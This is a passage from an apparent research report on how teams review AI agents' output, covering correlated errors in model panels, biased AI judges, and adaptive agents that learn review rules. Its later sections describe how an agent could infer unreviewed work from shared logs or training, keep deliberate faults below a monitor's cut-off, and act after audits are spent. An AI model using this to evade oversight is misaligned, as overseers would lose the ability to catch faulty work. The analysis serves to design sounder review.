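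That analysis assumes that the models can learn the correct rule, in which case they learn little from an example on which they all agree. A review team cannot assume this, because every model on a panel may have picked up the same false belief. That belief would not make the models disagree, so the panel would never send an item to a person because of it.

Gorbett and Jana's version takes little compute because the second model generates no text. The method runs the first model's answer through the second model and measures how improbable each token is under that model. The tests used only small models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this score separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model did not have to be stronger. In one pair of equal-sized models, the first model's own uncertainty had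 an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, while the second model's score reached 0.90. On trivia questions the comparison was closer, and for several pairs the first model's own uncertainty was the better signal.

### How agreement hides errors

Suppose two models each get 10% of items wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of items. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share is

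*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the error rate of each model. With *ρ* = 0.5 this comes to 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%. More than half of the first model's errors now fall on items that the second model also gets wrong.

Two models can both be wrong and still give different answers. If one model puts an effect at 12% and the other at 40%, and the truth is 3%, their disagreement sends the item to a person. The table covers 1,000 items and assumes that when both models are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

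| Per 1,000 items | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 10 | 55 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 6 | 33 |
| Items on which the models disagree | 184 | 112 |
| First model's 100 errors found by reviewing every disagreement | 94 | 67 |

Both pairs make the same number of errors, but the correlated pair disagrees less often, so disagreement reveals fewer of its errors. A team could easily mistake the lower disagreement rate for a sign of better work.

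If the models only judge whether an item is sound or faulty, the only way to be wrong about a faulty item is to call it sound. Models that all miss a fault therefore agree, so checking for disagreement would reveal none of the 55 shared errors, provided they were missed faults. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them.

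Adding a third model may help a lot or not at all. Suppose it also errs on 10% of items and its errors have the same correlation of 0.5 with those of each other model. All three could then be wrong together on anywhere from 1% to 5.5% of items. At 1%, the third model exposes most of the errors that the first two share, while at 5.5% it makes all of them too. The pairwise correlations are the same either way, so a team that wants to know how often all its models are wrong together has to count those failures directly, on items with known answers.

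Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared the errors of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, but the pattern recurred in a second set of mathematics problems and in programming.

### How alike are models' errors?

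*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models give the same wrong answer. It covers 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models answering 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two wrong answers matched on questions both got wrong. The average across pairs was 42% on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Models choosing at random among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

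Random choice is a lenient baseline, because any test-taker would find some wrong options more tempting than others. That matters for explaining why the models' errors are similar, but a reviewer who relies on disagreement will miss a shared error whatever its cause.

Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, made mistakes that were more alike. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. On the second leaderboard, their regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate, the prediction rises to about 74%.

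Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They compare how much two models agree with how much two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree on about 81.3% of them. If two models with that accuracy instead agree on 87%, their similarity is 0.30. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Similarity rose with accuracy across 130 models, which were grouped by accuracy and compared only with models from other developers.

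Part of this trend may come from wrong answer keys in the tests. As models improve, questions with wrong keys will make up a growing share of their remaining "errors", and good models will agree on those questions because they are right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) lists faulty keys and similar training text among the possible causes of shared errors. Both large studies also predate today's leading models.

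If the trend is real, its effect on review is mixed. Suppose two models improve from a 10% error rate to 2%, while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Shared errors, where both models are wrong on the same item, fall from 55 per 1,000 items to 16. But they rise from 55% to 80% of each model's errors, so disagreement becomes a worse guide to the errors that remain.

Newer measurements of the correlation between models vary too widely to give a single figure. In a pool of 15 models, Chen found an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one, slightly higher within a company's family of models than between families. Sánchez got 0.43 for six leading models with one way of marking the answers and 0.21 with another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured 0.77 for three models' forecasts of 568 events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human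 forecasters. Claude and Gemini's forecasts had a correlation of 0.74. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which scored how far responses deviated on 62 tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. The same two companies' models can therefore be strongly correlated on one kind of work and almost independent on another, so a team has to measure the correlation on its own kind of item.

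AI judges also favor models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% from a more accurate Llama model. A monitor related to the agent it checks is likely to be too generous in the same way.

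### Choosing a panel

Correlated errors are a reason to build panels from models that fail on different items. Asking one model repeatedly is a poor substitute, because averaging its answers removes random variation but leaves any error it makes every time. Averaging across models may not help much either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* studied rough numerical estimates by up to 15 small models. Averaging would have cut the overall bias by a factor of nearly four in most comparisons if the models' biases had been independent, but in most comparisons the bias hardly fell.

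Coming from different companies is only a rough sign that two models make different errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better one by measuring how differently models organise their text. They ran ordinary file compression on 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Compressing two texts together saves more space than compressing them separately if the texts share patterns, so the compressed sizes gave a measure of difference for each pair of models. They then compared this measure with the pair's mistakes on ten unrelated tests.

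The most different pairs of models agreed on wrong answers, beyond chance, about half as much as the least different pairs (0.086 against 0.167). How much the outputs differed in meaning had almost no effect on this agreement (0.139 against 0.141). The method needs no access to a model's internals and no marked answers, so a team could use it to shortlist models. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether panels chosen this way catch more errors.

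Adding weaker models to increase diversity makes disagreement a less reliable sign of error. Suppose the model under review errs on 10% of items and the checker errs independently on 30%. Per 1,000 items, the checker would disagree with 70 wrong answers and 270 correct ones, so only about one disagreement in five would point to an error in the work, compared with one in two if the checker also erred on 10%. With the weaker checker, a team that can review 90 items would have about 340 disagreements to choose from.

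Chen similarly found that voting can reduce accuracy. On the harder test, majority votes across all 455 possible trios of the 15 models were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than each trio's best member, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. Among models of similar quality, a mixed panel beat repeated answers from the single best model by about 2.7 points. The advantage was smaller, and not statistically significant, on mathematics problems where the models' errors were more correlated.

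Multiple-choice tests probably understate how often a whole panel of models will be wrong about agents' reports and code, which have no list of options. When Chen's models answered 79 graduate-level science questions with options, at least one model was right every time. Without the options, no model was right on 10 of the 79. Some cases where the whole panel is wrong will still show up as disagreement, because without options the models can give a wider range of wrong answers.

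Models can also agree because they take the same shortcut. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) asked six open-weight models to compare pairs of responses that each won on some criteria. The instructions told the models to declare such cases undecided and not to count criteria, but the models named a winner in 9% to 81% of them. In all 577 cases where a model kept its choice after the responses swapped places, it had chosen the response that won on more criteria. Turning on step-by-step reasoning almost eliminated the problem on this simplified task. On real text, though, in 30% of cases GPT-6.1-sol left out the assumption its choice depended on. A panel of such models could be confident and unanimous about a question that its instructions leave for a person to settle.

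It therefore makes sense to use disagreement to move items up the queue, but not to use agreement to remove them. *ReviewMap* (2026), which uses models to label comments in scientific peer review, marks disagreement for closer reading but does not treat unanimity as a reason to skip inspection.

### Bad work on purpose

Uncertainty measures can miss deliberate errors, because an agent that changed a result on purpose may have no doubt about it. The agent's stated confidence is also not independent evidence, since it comes from the agent under review. Repeated runs may all contain the same deliberate fault if every copy of the model has the same aim. Gulati and Wunder explicitly limit their results to settings where nobody manipulates the answers, the scores or the review.

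A different model may still flag the work. But like a second monitor, it helps most when it has different evidence, such as the raw data behind a well-written summary.

Probes might do better here, but the evidence is inconclusive. Gulati and Wunder point out that a model's belief about an answer usually matches the truth, so a probe trained on marked answers may have learned to detect either one. If a model gives an answer that it represents internally as wrong, a probe that tracks belief might flag it, while one that has learned what honest mistakes look like might not. Neither Gulati and Wunder nor Wang tested a model that was doing bad work on purpose.

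## What happens when the party under review learns what goes unchecked?

Most of the evidence for ranking items by suspicion, stakes or uncertainty comes from tumours, honest mistakes and other faults that don't move in response to review. An *adaptive adversary* is a party under review that changes its behaviour based on what it learns about the review rule. It can move its faults to items that nobody reads, and the review team's own figures may show no change.

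To adapt, a party needs to know something about the rule, such as that people read only what a monitor scores highly. It also needs to be able to tell, before doing the work, whether people are likely to review an item, and it needs some freedom to move its bad work to items they are unlikely to review. If any of these conditions is missing, the rule works much better. For example, an agent that knows about a cut-off but can't predict the monitor's scores doesn't know which items people are unlikely to review. An agent that writes only shared scoring scripts, all of which people read, has no unreviewed item in which to put a fault.

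### How an AI system could learn the rule

Public text is one source of information about what goes unchecked. Companies publish accounts of how they oversee their agents, and models learn from such text in training or read it while they work. If a company writes that people review all high-risk changes, a capable model can infer that routine changes get less attention, even without knowing the exact cut-off. Such knowledge is vague and may be out of date.

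Records that copies of a model share, such as task logs, notes left for later runs and reviewers' comments, can also reveal what goes unchecked. If people review 90 of 1,000 items a day, an agent that produces one item a day will see a review of its own work about once every 11 days, but copies that can read each other's records will see 90 reviews a day.

Training can also teach a model the review rule without any intention on the model's part. Suppose a model in training writes code and documentation, and people review all of the code but none of the documentation. Skipping a tedious check earns the model one extra point of reward, because it finishes more tasks, but it loses five points if a reviewer notices. If reviewers catch 70% of the skipped checks in code, skipping one there changes the reward by an average of 1 − 0.7 × 5 = −2.5 points, while skipping one in documentation adds one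 point.

At first the model occasionally skips the check in both code and documentation because its behaviour varies. Training makes a behaviour more or less likely in similar situations, depending on the reward it earned. The model can distinguish code from documentation, so its behaviour can change separately in each. After many rounds it rarely skips the check in code and often skips it in documentation. This can happen without the model knowing that reviewers exist or intending to deceive them.

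Suppose the habit started at 10% in both code and documentation, then fell to 1% in code and rose to 30% in documentation. If the model does equal amounts of each, its overall rate has risen from 10% to 15.5%, but reviewers who check only the code have seen a drop from 10% to 1%.

Training will not always separate code from documentation this clearly. The penalty in code may make the model more careful everywhere, especially if it processes the two kinds of work similarly. And if skipping the check in documentation earns no extra reward, training does not reinforce the habit there. But Bowkis and colleagues' point that training on approval removes only the mistakes reviewers notice applies most strongly to work that reviewers never see.

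### Why a fixed cut-off can fail completely

Suppose a team's monitor scores 400 of 500 known faults above the cut-off, so its recall is 80%. That figure describes faults from agents that paid no attention to the cut-off. If another agent keeps all its bad work below the cut-off, the same monitor with the same cut-off has zero recall on that agent's faults.

Recall falls in proportion to the share of faults that come from such an agent. If the agent produces a quarter of next month's faults and the rest are honest errors, recall will fall from 80% to 0.75 × 80% = 60%.

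The team is unlikely to notice, because retesting the monitor on the archive will give 80% every time. Adding new faults to the archive makes the measurement more misleading, because people find most of them in items that the monitor flagged. If the team adds 100 new faults and the monitor had flagged every one, measured recall rises to 500 out of 600, or 83%, even if actual recall has collapsed.

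A cut-off may still limit what the adversary can do. If the most harmful faults always score highly, an adversary that wants to stay below the cut-off has to settle for less harmful ones. How much this protects depends on how hard it is to make a harmful item look harmless.

### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. The Contestant sees the rule and may spend resources to change a case before the Jury judges it. The Jury wants its verdicts to be right about the original cases, while the Contestant wants acceptance without spending too much.

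The introduction to "Strategic Classification" gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

In the model, acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. If *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing case *x* into case *y*, the Contestant makes the change only when the rule would reject *x*, would accept *y*, and

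*c*(*x*, *y*) < 2.

The Jury can allow for this by making the rule stricter. Suppose a monitor scores items from 0 to 100, people review everything above 80, and an agent finds it worthwhile to lower a faulty item's score by at most 15 points. If people review everything above 65 instead, they will still review any faulty item that would have scored above 80 had the agent not lowered its score.

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 65 is difficult because it adds work. If 90 items a day score above 80 and 240 score above 65, and each takes 20 minutes to read, the daily reading rises from 30 hours to 80. Announcing the lower cut-off without finding the time would not help, because if people still read only the top 90 items, the real cut-off is still about 80.

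Stricter rules can also burden people who have done nothing wrong. If the school raises its requirement to offset the unread books, even families who would have qualified honestly must buy more books. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) defines a rule's "cost of strategy" as the extra effort it leads qualified people to make, and subtracts this from the rule's accuracy.

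All of this assumes that changing a case takes effort. If every case can be made acceptable with less than 2 units of effort, any rule that accepts at least one case ends up accepting all of them. A review team would then learn nothing about the adversary's work from the monitor's scores, and lowering the cut-off would not help unless people reviewed every item.

In practice, then, it matters which features of an item are hard to change. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to a malicious site defeats the message's purpose. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimates of how hard features were to change were quite wrong. Similarly, an agent can easily reword a research report to satisfy a monitor, but it is much harder to change what the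 monitor finds by rerunning the experiment.

The method is efficient when costs have a simple structure, as when each version of a message has a value to the spammer and the cost of a change is the value lost. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a related result for the weaker goal of finding a locally best rule. A more basic problem is that a review team rarely knows what changing an item would cost an AI agent.

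### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

The game also assumes that the Contestant knows the rule from the start. In practice, people have to learn it, and field experiments show how quickly they can.

For *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019) worked with Nina Singh of the Rajasthan Police on a campaign against drunk driving. Breathalyser checks had been extremely rare before the campaign. The police chief in each area named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned police stations to hold evening checkpoints always at the best place, to rotate them among the three, or to hold none. A 2010 pilot covered 40 stations, and the main campaign in 2011 covered 183.

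Over the campaign and the following 90 days, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% across all stations with checkpoints, compared with those without. Most of this reduction came from rotating checkpoints, which reduced night accidents by 29% and night deaths by 30%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The paper's abstract attributes the 17% and 25% to rotating checkpoints, but its results section reports them for both kinds combined. CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a separate summary of the trial, also gives 29–30% for rotating checkpoints.

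The police held the fixed checkpoints at the best spots, so these should have caught more drunk drivers than the rotating ones if drivers had not reacted. In areas with one checkpoint a week, they did catch more for the first two weeks. In areas with more frequent checks, that advantage disappeared within those two weeks. After six weeks, fixed checkpoints caught fewer drunk drivers per night where checks were more frequent, but rotating checkpoints did not.

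However, drivers did not simply switch to the next road. At the end of the campaign, police held one checkpoint at the second-best place in each area. In areas where all the earlier checkpoints had been at the best place, police caught significantly fewer drunk drivers than in areas with no campaign. Perhaps drivers who had seen police on one road expected them on others. Daytime accidents rose in areas with rotating checkpoints, possibly because some people started drinking earlier. Across all stations with checkpoints, the total number of day and night accidents did not change significantly.

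Duflo and colleagues argue that the best way to place police checkpoints depends on how fast drivers learn about them. Until drivers know about a crackdown, police catch the most offenders by concentrating on the most popular road. Once drivers learn, spreading the checkpoints across roads works better. By the same reasoning, reading the most suspicious items first may work well when a monitor is new but become the wrong strategy as the AI under review learns what the monitor flags.

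### Fish sellers in Chile

Each September, Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, while it reproduces. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, studied enforcement of the 2015 ban among 106 groups of market vendors. Each group moves between several street markets over the week. Government inspectors visited 83 of the groups, 39 on a predictable schedule and 44 on days the researchers varied at random. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and was fined $200, about two weeks' earnings. Mystery shoppers recorded whether they could buy hake.

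Predictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 6.0 percentage points, which was not significantly different from zero. Unpredictable visits reduced it by 19.2 points.

| Outcome | Predictable checks | Unpredictable checks | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night accidents, Rajasthan | No significant change | −29% | Yes |
| Night deaths, Rajasthan | No significant change | −30% | No |
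| Stalls selling hake, Chile | −6.0 points (not significant) | −19.2 points | Yes (*p* = 0.036) |

Vendors inspected on predictable schedules seem to have moved their sales to markets and weekdays without inspections. This part of the evidence is weaker, because the fisheries agency chose which of a group's markets to visit rather than selecting them at random.

Vendors also learned to get past inspectors who did come. They hid their hake or claimed that they had frozen it before the ban. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas did one or the other, compared with none in areas far from any inspections. Inspections therefore reduced open sales of fresh hake by 17.8 points but total sales by only 13.0, which is not statistically significant. In AI review terms, moving sales to an unvisited market lowers recall, while disguising the fish lowers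 the catch rate. Unpredictable visits mainly help with recall.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also report that frequent visits backfired because they gave vendors more chances to learn. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16.2 points and more frequent visits by 7.0, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.28). The same effect is plausible for AI agents, since every review comment reveals some of what reviewers notice, but this trial is weak evidence for reviewing less.

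Telling consumers about the ban worked nearly as well as inspections. It reduced total sales by about 13 points, and vendors who faced only the information campaign did not hide or freeze any fish. A campaign that makes breaking the rules less profitable gives vendors no inspection to evade. Similarly, an AI developer could stop rewarding a model for finishing tasks quickly when that reward makes skipping checks worthwhile.

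According to J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, the government later expanded the information campaigns and made its inspections less predictable.

### Spanish firms below the line

Spain's tax rule is close to a pure fixed cut-off. Firms with more than about €6 million in annual revenue come under a special unit with more auditors per taxpayer, but they pay the same taxes under the same procedures as smaller firms. *Large Companies Managing Units*, a page from the tax agency (Agencia Tributaria), gives the exact limit as €6,010,121.04.

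In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) examined company accounts from 1995 to 2007, when the limit did not change, and found that unusually many firms reported revenue just below it. To measure this excess, they estimated how many firms would have reported each level of revenue without the limit, then compared those estimates with the actual numbers. Firms near the limit reduced their reported revenue by an average of €94,000, or about 1.6%. Those that moved below it reduced theirs by between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%. These figures come from the working paper. In the published version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) also find that firms gather below the limit to avoid closer monitoring.

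Some of these firms could really have sold less, but that alone does not explain the pattern of their reported costs. Firms were also more likely to stay below the limit in industries whose sales leave a paper trail, where the extra auditors would have found more.

The cut-off remained useful because hiding revenue is costly. A firm may need a second set of books or have to turn down customers who want to pay by card. A firm with revenue of €6.3 million might find this worthwhile, but one with €20 million could hardly pass for a €6 million firm. Some firms just above the limit stayed there. Changing how an item looks may be much easier for an AI agent than hiding revenue is for a company, so a fixed cut-off in AI review could become unreliable for more than the items just below it.

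Reviewers can also use this method by plotting their monitor's scores and looking for an unexpected pile-up just below the cut-off. A pile-up would be a good reason to read some of those items, but its absence proves little, because an agent that can easily lower its scores may stay well below the cut-off.

### Keeping the rule secret

If the party under review does not know the rule, it cannot aim for the gaps, so recall measured on past faults remains a fair guide to future recall. A rule can also keep working after reviews stop if the party does not know it. In Rajasthan, the reduction in night accidents in areas with rotating checkpoints was almost as large in the 90 days after the campaign as during it. The gap between rotating and fixed checkpoints grew in that period. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to drivers noticing the end of checks more easily when the checks had always been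 in one place.

But a review rule becomes harder to keep secret the longer it is used. Hardt and colleagues warn that details of a rule may leak and that outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. Suppose people review 9% of items on average but secretly never review one kind, which accounts for 50 of the day's 1,000 items. If they reviewed that kind at the average rate, the chance of seeing no reviews among 50 items would be 0.91⁵⁰, or just under 1%. Fifty unreviewed items are therefore strong evidence of a gap. An agent that produced one such item a day would need 50 days to collect that evidence, but copies that produced all 50 between them and shared records would have it after one day.

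A team can keep agents from quickly learning what goes unchecked by not telling them which items people reviewed, or by delaying its comments. The agents then lose corrections that would have improved their work. In training, the team cannot hide its review pattern at all, because a penalty only works if it changes the model's behaviour, and the pattern of penalties teaches the model which work gets reviewed.

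Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. If a company does not disclose what it leaves unreviewed, outsiders cannot tell whether it has overlooked a dangerous kind of work, or whether it reviews much at all. Redwood Research's criticism of Anthropic's training checks, for example, drew on errors Anthropic had disclosed. Hardt and colleagues note that regulations sometimes require transparency where the public interest is at stake, though they accept that some classifiers may work well only if they are kept secret.

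A company can disclose much about its reviews without revealing which items will go unchecked. It could publish the kinds of work it reviews, the share of each kind that it reviews and the number of faults found, while keeping each day's selection secret. Drivers in Rajasthan could have known all three checkpoint sites and still not known which one the police would use that night. A rule that selects some items at random preserves this uncertainty even when everyone has read the rule.

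## How much protection does random selection add?

Random selection hides which items people will review, but a party that knows the odds of review may still decide that introducing a fault is worth the risk. Random selection will deter it only if it would lose a lot by getting caught compared with what it could gain. Otherwise, the protection comes from catching it eventually, which takes either many faults or a high review rate.

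### The inspection game

The mathematics comes from arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events that might be nuclear tests. The inspected party may tamper with the pool being sampled to make a violation harder to find. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

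In the version that fits AI review best, the reviewer moves first by announcing how likely people are to review each kind of item, and then sticks to it. The adversary sees these chances and decides whether to put in a fault, and where. Let *x* be the chance of a review and *d* the catch rate. An uncaught fault gains the adversary *g*, and a caught one costs it *L*. Its expected payoff from a fault is

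(1 − *dx*)*g* − *dxL* = *g* − *dx*(*g* + *L*).

Honest work has a payoff of zero in this game, so reviews deter the adversary when

*x* ≥ *g* / (*d*(*g* + *L*)).

No review rate can deter the adversary if the catch rate is below *g*/(*g* + *L*). For example, if the adversary loses as much from being caught (*L*) as it gains from an uncaught fault (*g*), reviewers must catch at least half of the faults they see. If they catch only 40%, the adversary still gains on average, even when people review every item. Speeding up reviews to cover more items can therefore remove the deterrent if it pushes the catch rate below this threshold.

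### Dividing reviews between high-stakes and routine items

Suppose agents produce 1,000 high-stakes items and 9,000 routine ones. An adversary gains 10 from an uncaught fault in a high-stakes item and 1 from an uncaught fault in a routine item, and loses 10 if a fault of either kind is caught. A review catches a fault 80% of the time. Deterring faults then requires reviewing 10/(0.8 × 20), or 62.5%, of high-stakes items and 1/(0.8 × 11), or about 11.4%, of routine ones, for a total of about 1,650 reviews.

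A team with fewer reviews can still reduce what the adversary expects to gain from its best option. With 500 reviews, it should review a random half of the high-stakes items and ignore the routine ones. A fault in a high-stakes item then has an expected payoff of 2, still more than the 1 from an unreviewed routine item. If the team kept ignoring routine items beyond about 560 reviews, they would become the better target, so it should then divide its reviews to give both kinds the same payoff.

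| Reviews | High-stakes items reviewed | Routine items reviewed | Adversary's best payoff | Best payoff if every item has the same chance of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 0% | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 59% | 5% | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,650 | 63% | 11% | 0 | 7.4 |

The last column shows that an even lottery adds little protection. Most of its reviews go to routine items, and the adversary can put its fault in a high-stakes item that people probably won't read. Random selection works much better when each item's chance of review depends on what the adversary could gain from a fault there.

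Random selection also helps most when people can't read all the high-stakes items. If the team always read the same 500, an adversary that knew which ones could use one of the other 500 and gain the full 10. Drawing the 500 at random cuts that gain to 2. With 1,000 reviews, though, the team could read every high-stakes item. The adversary would then turn to routine items and gain 1, not much more than the 0.6 in the table. Reading every high-stakes item would also catch more of the honest errors in them, so a team worried about both the adversary and honest errors might reasonably prefer it.

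If the team uses the mixed rule, it should lean slightly towards high-stakes items. At exactly 59% and 5%, the adversary has no preference between the two kinds of item. Moving ten reviews from routine to high-stakes items makes routine items the better target, and a fault in one of those presumably does about a tenth of the harm.

### When the adversary can count the reviews

The calculation so far assumes that every item has the same chance of review throughout the day. If reviewers use up their budget by four o'clock, an agent that observes this can infer that nobody will check its evening work.

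von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a game in which an inspector spreads a few inspections over a longer period and the other party can count them. Suppose a team can make one audit in three days, an audit always catches a fault made that day, and a catch costs the agent as much as an uncaught fault would gain it. The best schedule gives the first and second days a 25% chance each and the last day 50%. An agent that misbehaves on the first day succeeds 75% of the time and gets caught 25% of the time, so its payoff is half of a sure gain. It can also wait until the audit has happened and then misbehave safely. That works only if the audit falls on the first or second day, so its payoff is again one half. With equal odds for all three days, waiting would succeed two thirds of the time.

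If the agent couldn't tell whether the audit had happened, equal odds would be best and would limit the agent's payoff to one third. A team can get this advantage by drawing its random sample after the day's work is done, if a later review can still prevent the harm.

Reviewers rarely know how many violations the other party plans or how much it gains from each. The best schedule in von Stengel's model does not depend on either, as long as the penalty is proportional to the gain.

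Random audits can protect a team better if it commits to the odds in advance. In a two-day version with one audit, suppose that a caught fault does the team half as much harm as an uncaught one. If the team decides each day whether to audit, its expected loss is two thirds of the harm from an uncaught fault. If it commits to the same odds in advance, the loss falls to one third, because the agent then behaves properly for as long as an audit remains. But an inspector who sees only good behaviour has a reason to stop inspecting. A team that has found nothing for months may cut its random reviews to save time, and agents that learn of the cut have less reason to behave.

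### What would an AI system lose?

The risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects mild consequences, as Ikle (1960) pointed out about governments in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*. *L* was a $200 fine and the lost fish for the fish sellers in Chile, but it is much harder to say what *L* is for an AI system.

A developer can retrain a model, take away its permissions or shut it down. These are losses only to a system that has aims they would frustrate and considers such consequences before acting. For such a system, *L* could be very large, because copies share a model and all of them might lose access if one is caught. But a model that expects its developer to replace it next month might have little left to lose. A bad habit from training may involve no weighing of consequences. Penalties during training can weaken the habit, but the prospect of a penalty after release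 may have no effect.

The protection random selection adds depends heavily on *L*, and there seems to be no reliable estimate of *L* for any AI system. If *L* were 100 instead of 10, full deterrence in the example would take about 225 reviews instead of 1,650. If *L* were 1, the team could not deter faults in high-stakes items even by reviewing all of them.

When *L* is zero, reviews don't deter the adversary and help only by catching faults. The team should then spend all of its first 1,000 reviews on the high-stakes items. At a catch rate of 80%, a fault in a high-stakes item that is certain to be reviewed still gains the adversary 2 on average, compared with 1 for a fault in an unreviewed routine item.

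### Catching repeated faults

An adversary that can't be deterred may still need many faults to achieve anything, and each one is another chance to catch it. If people review a random share *x* of all items, the chance of catching at least one of *n* faults is

1 − (1 − *dx*)ⁿ.

The table assumes perfect reviewers.

| Share reviewed | 1 fault | 10 faults | 100 faults | 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
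| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Reviewing 0.2% of items at random gives almost no protection against a single fault and an 18% chance of catching at least one of 100. On average, an adversary would commit 499 faults before one was caught. A team that wants a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 faults has to review about 3% of all items, or almost 4% if reviewers catch only 80% of the faults they examine.

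These figures assume that each review is an independent chance to notice the fault. If an agent makes the same kind of fault every time and reviewers don't know how to recognise it, a hundred reviews may be no better than one. For instance, if reviewers always recognise 80% of the kinds of fault and never recognise the rest, the chance of catching the agent will approach 80% but never exceed it, however often the agent repeats its fault.

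Random review also has to catch misconduct in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models agreements with a "critical time", the longest illegal activity may go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. If an agent slightly exaggerates a hundred safety results over six months, the release decision might come before anyone draws one of those results for review. But if reviewers catch one early, the team also has reason to distrust similar work by other copies of the agent.

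### Games with real alerts

Hospitals face a similar problem with medical records. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open records about 1.8 million times on a typical workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy officers can check. An employee can set one off by opening the record of a neighbour or someone with the same last name. In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) designed a policy for choosing which alerts to audit when employees know the policy.

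The policy caps the number of audits for each type of alert and randomly picks the order in which the types are audited. In a small invented case, four types produced 19 alerts on average and the auditor could check 10. The best policy capped every type at three audits and picked one of four orders, with probabilities ranging from 8% to 41%. The type that came last usually got only one audit, but an employee could not know in advance which type that would be.

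Yan and colleagues then used 28 workdays of Vanderbilt's logs to model seven types of alert, which averaged about 420 in total. In the model, each of 50 employees could snoop on one of 50 patients. An employee gained between 10 and 27 from snooping, depending on the type of alert, and lost 15 if caught. Under the policy, no employee stood to gain from snooping once there were at least 90 audits, which is less than a quarter of the average number of alerts.

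The comparison with simpler policies is more informative than the figure of 90. Always auditing types in the same order, most harmful first, did very poorly because employees could choose a type the auditor never reached. Drawing the order at random with the same caps did worse than the full policy, and so did choosing the caps at random. Results were similar for a second dataset of 1,000 credit applications with five types of fraud alert.

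These audits were not tested on real employees. Yan and colleagues chose the payoffs for convenience and assumed that employees are fully rational, that each makes at most one attempt, and that an audit always exposes a violation. They also optimised their policy for the same game they used to score it, which gave it an advantage over the simpler ones. The budget needed to deter everyone would change with the payoffs. The weakness of a fixed order is a safer conclusion, because it comes from the order's predictability and agrees with the field experiments on police checkpoints and fish markets.

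*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) assumes an even better-informed attacker. The attacker knows which alerts are waiting, what the defender has investigated before and the odds of every choice the defender might make, but not which choice is randomly selected this time. The paper's method trains a defender against an attacker, then trains a new attacker to beat that defender, and so on. At each step it finds the best random mixture of all the defenders trained so far.

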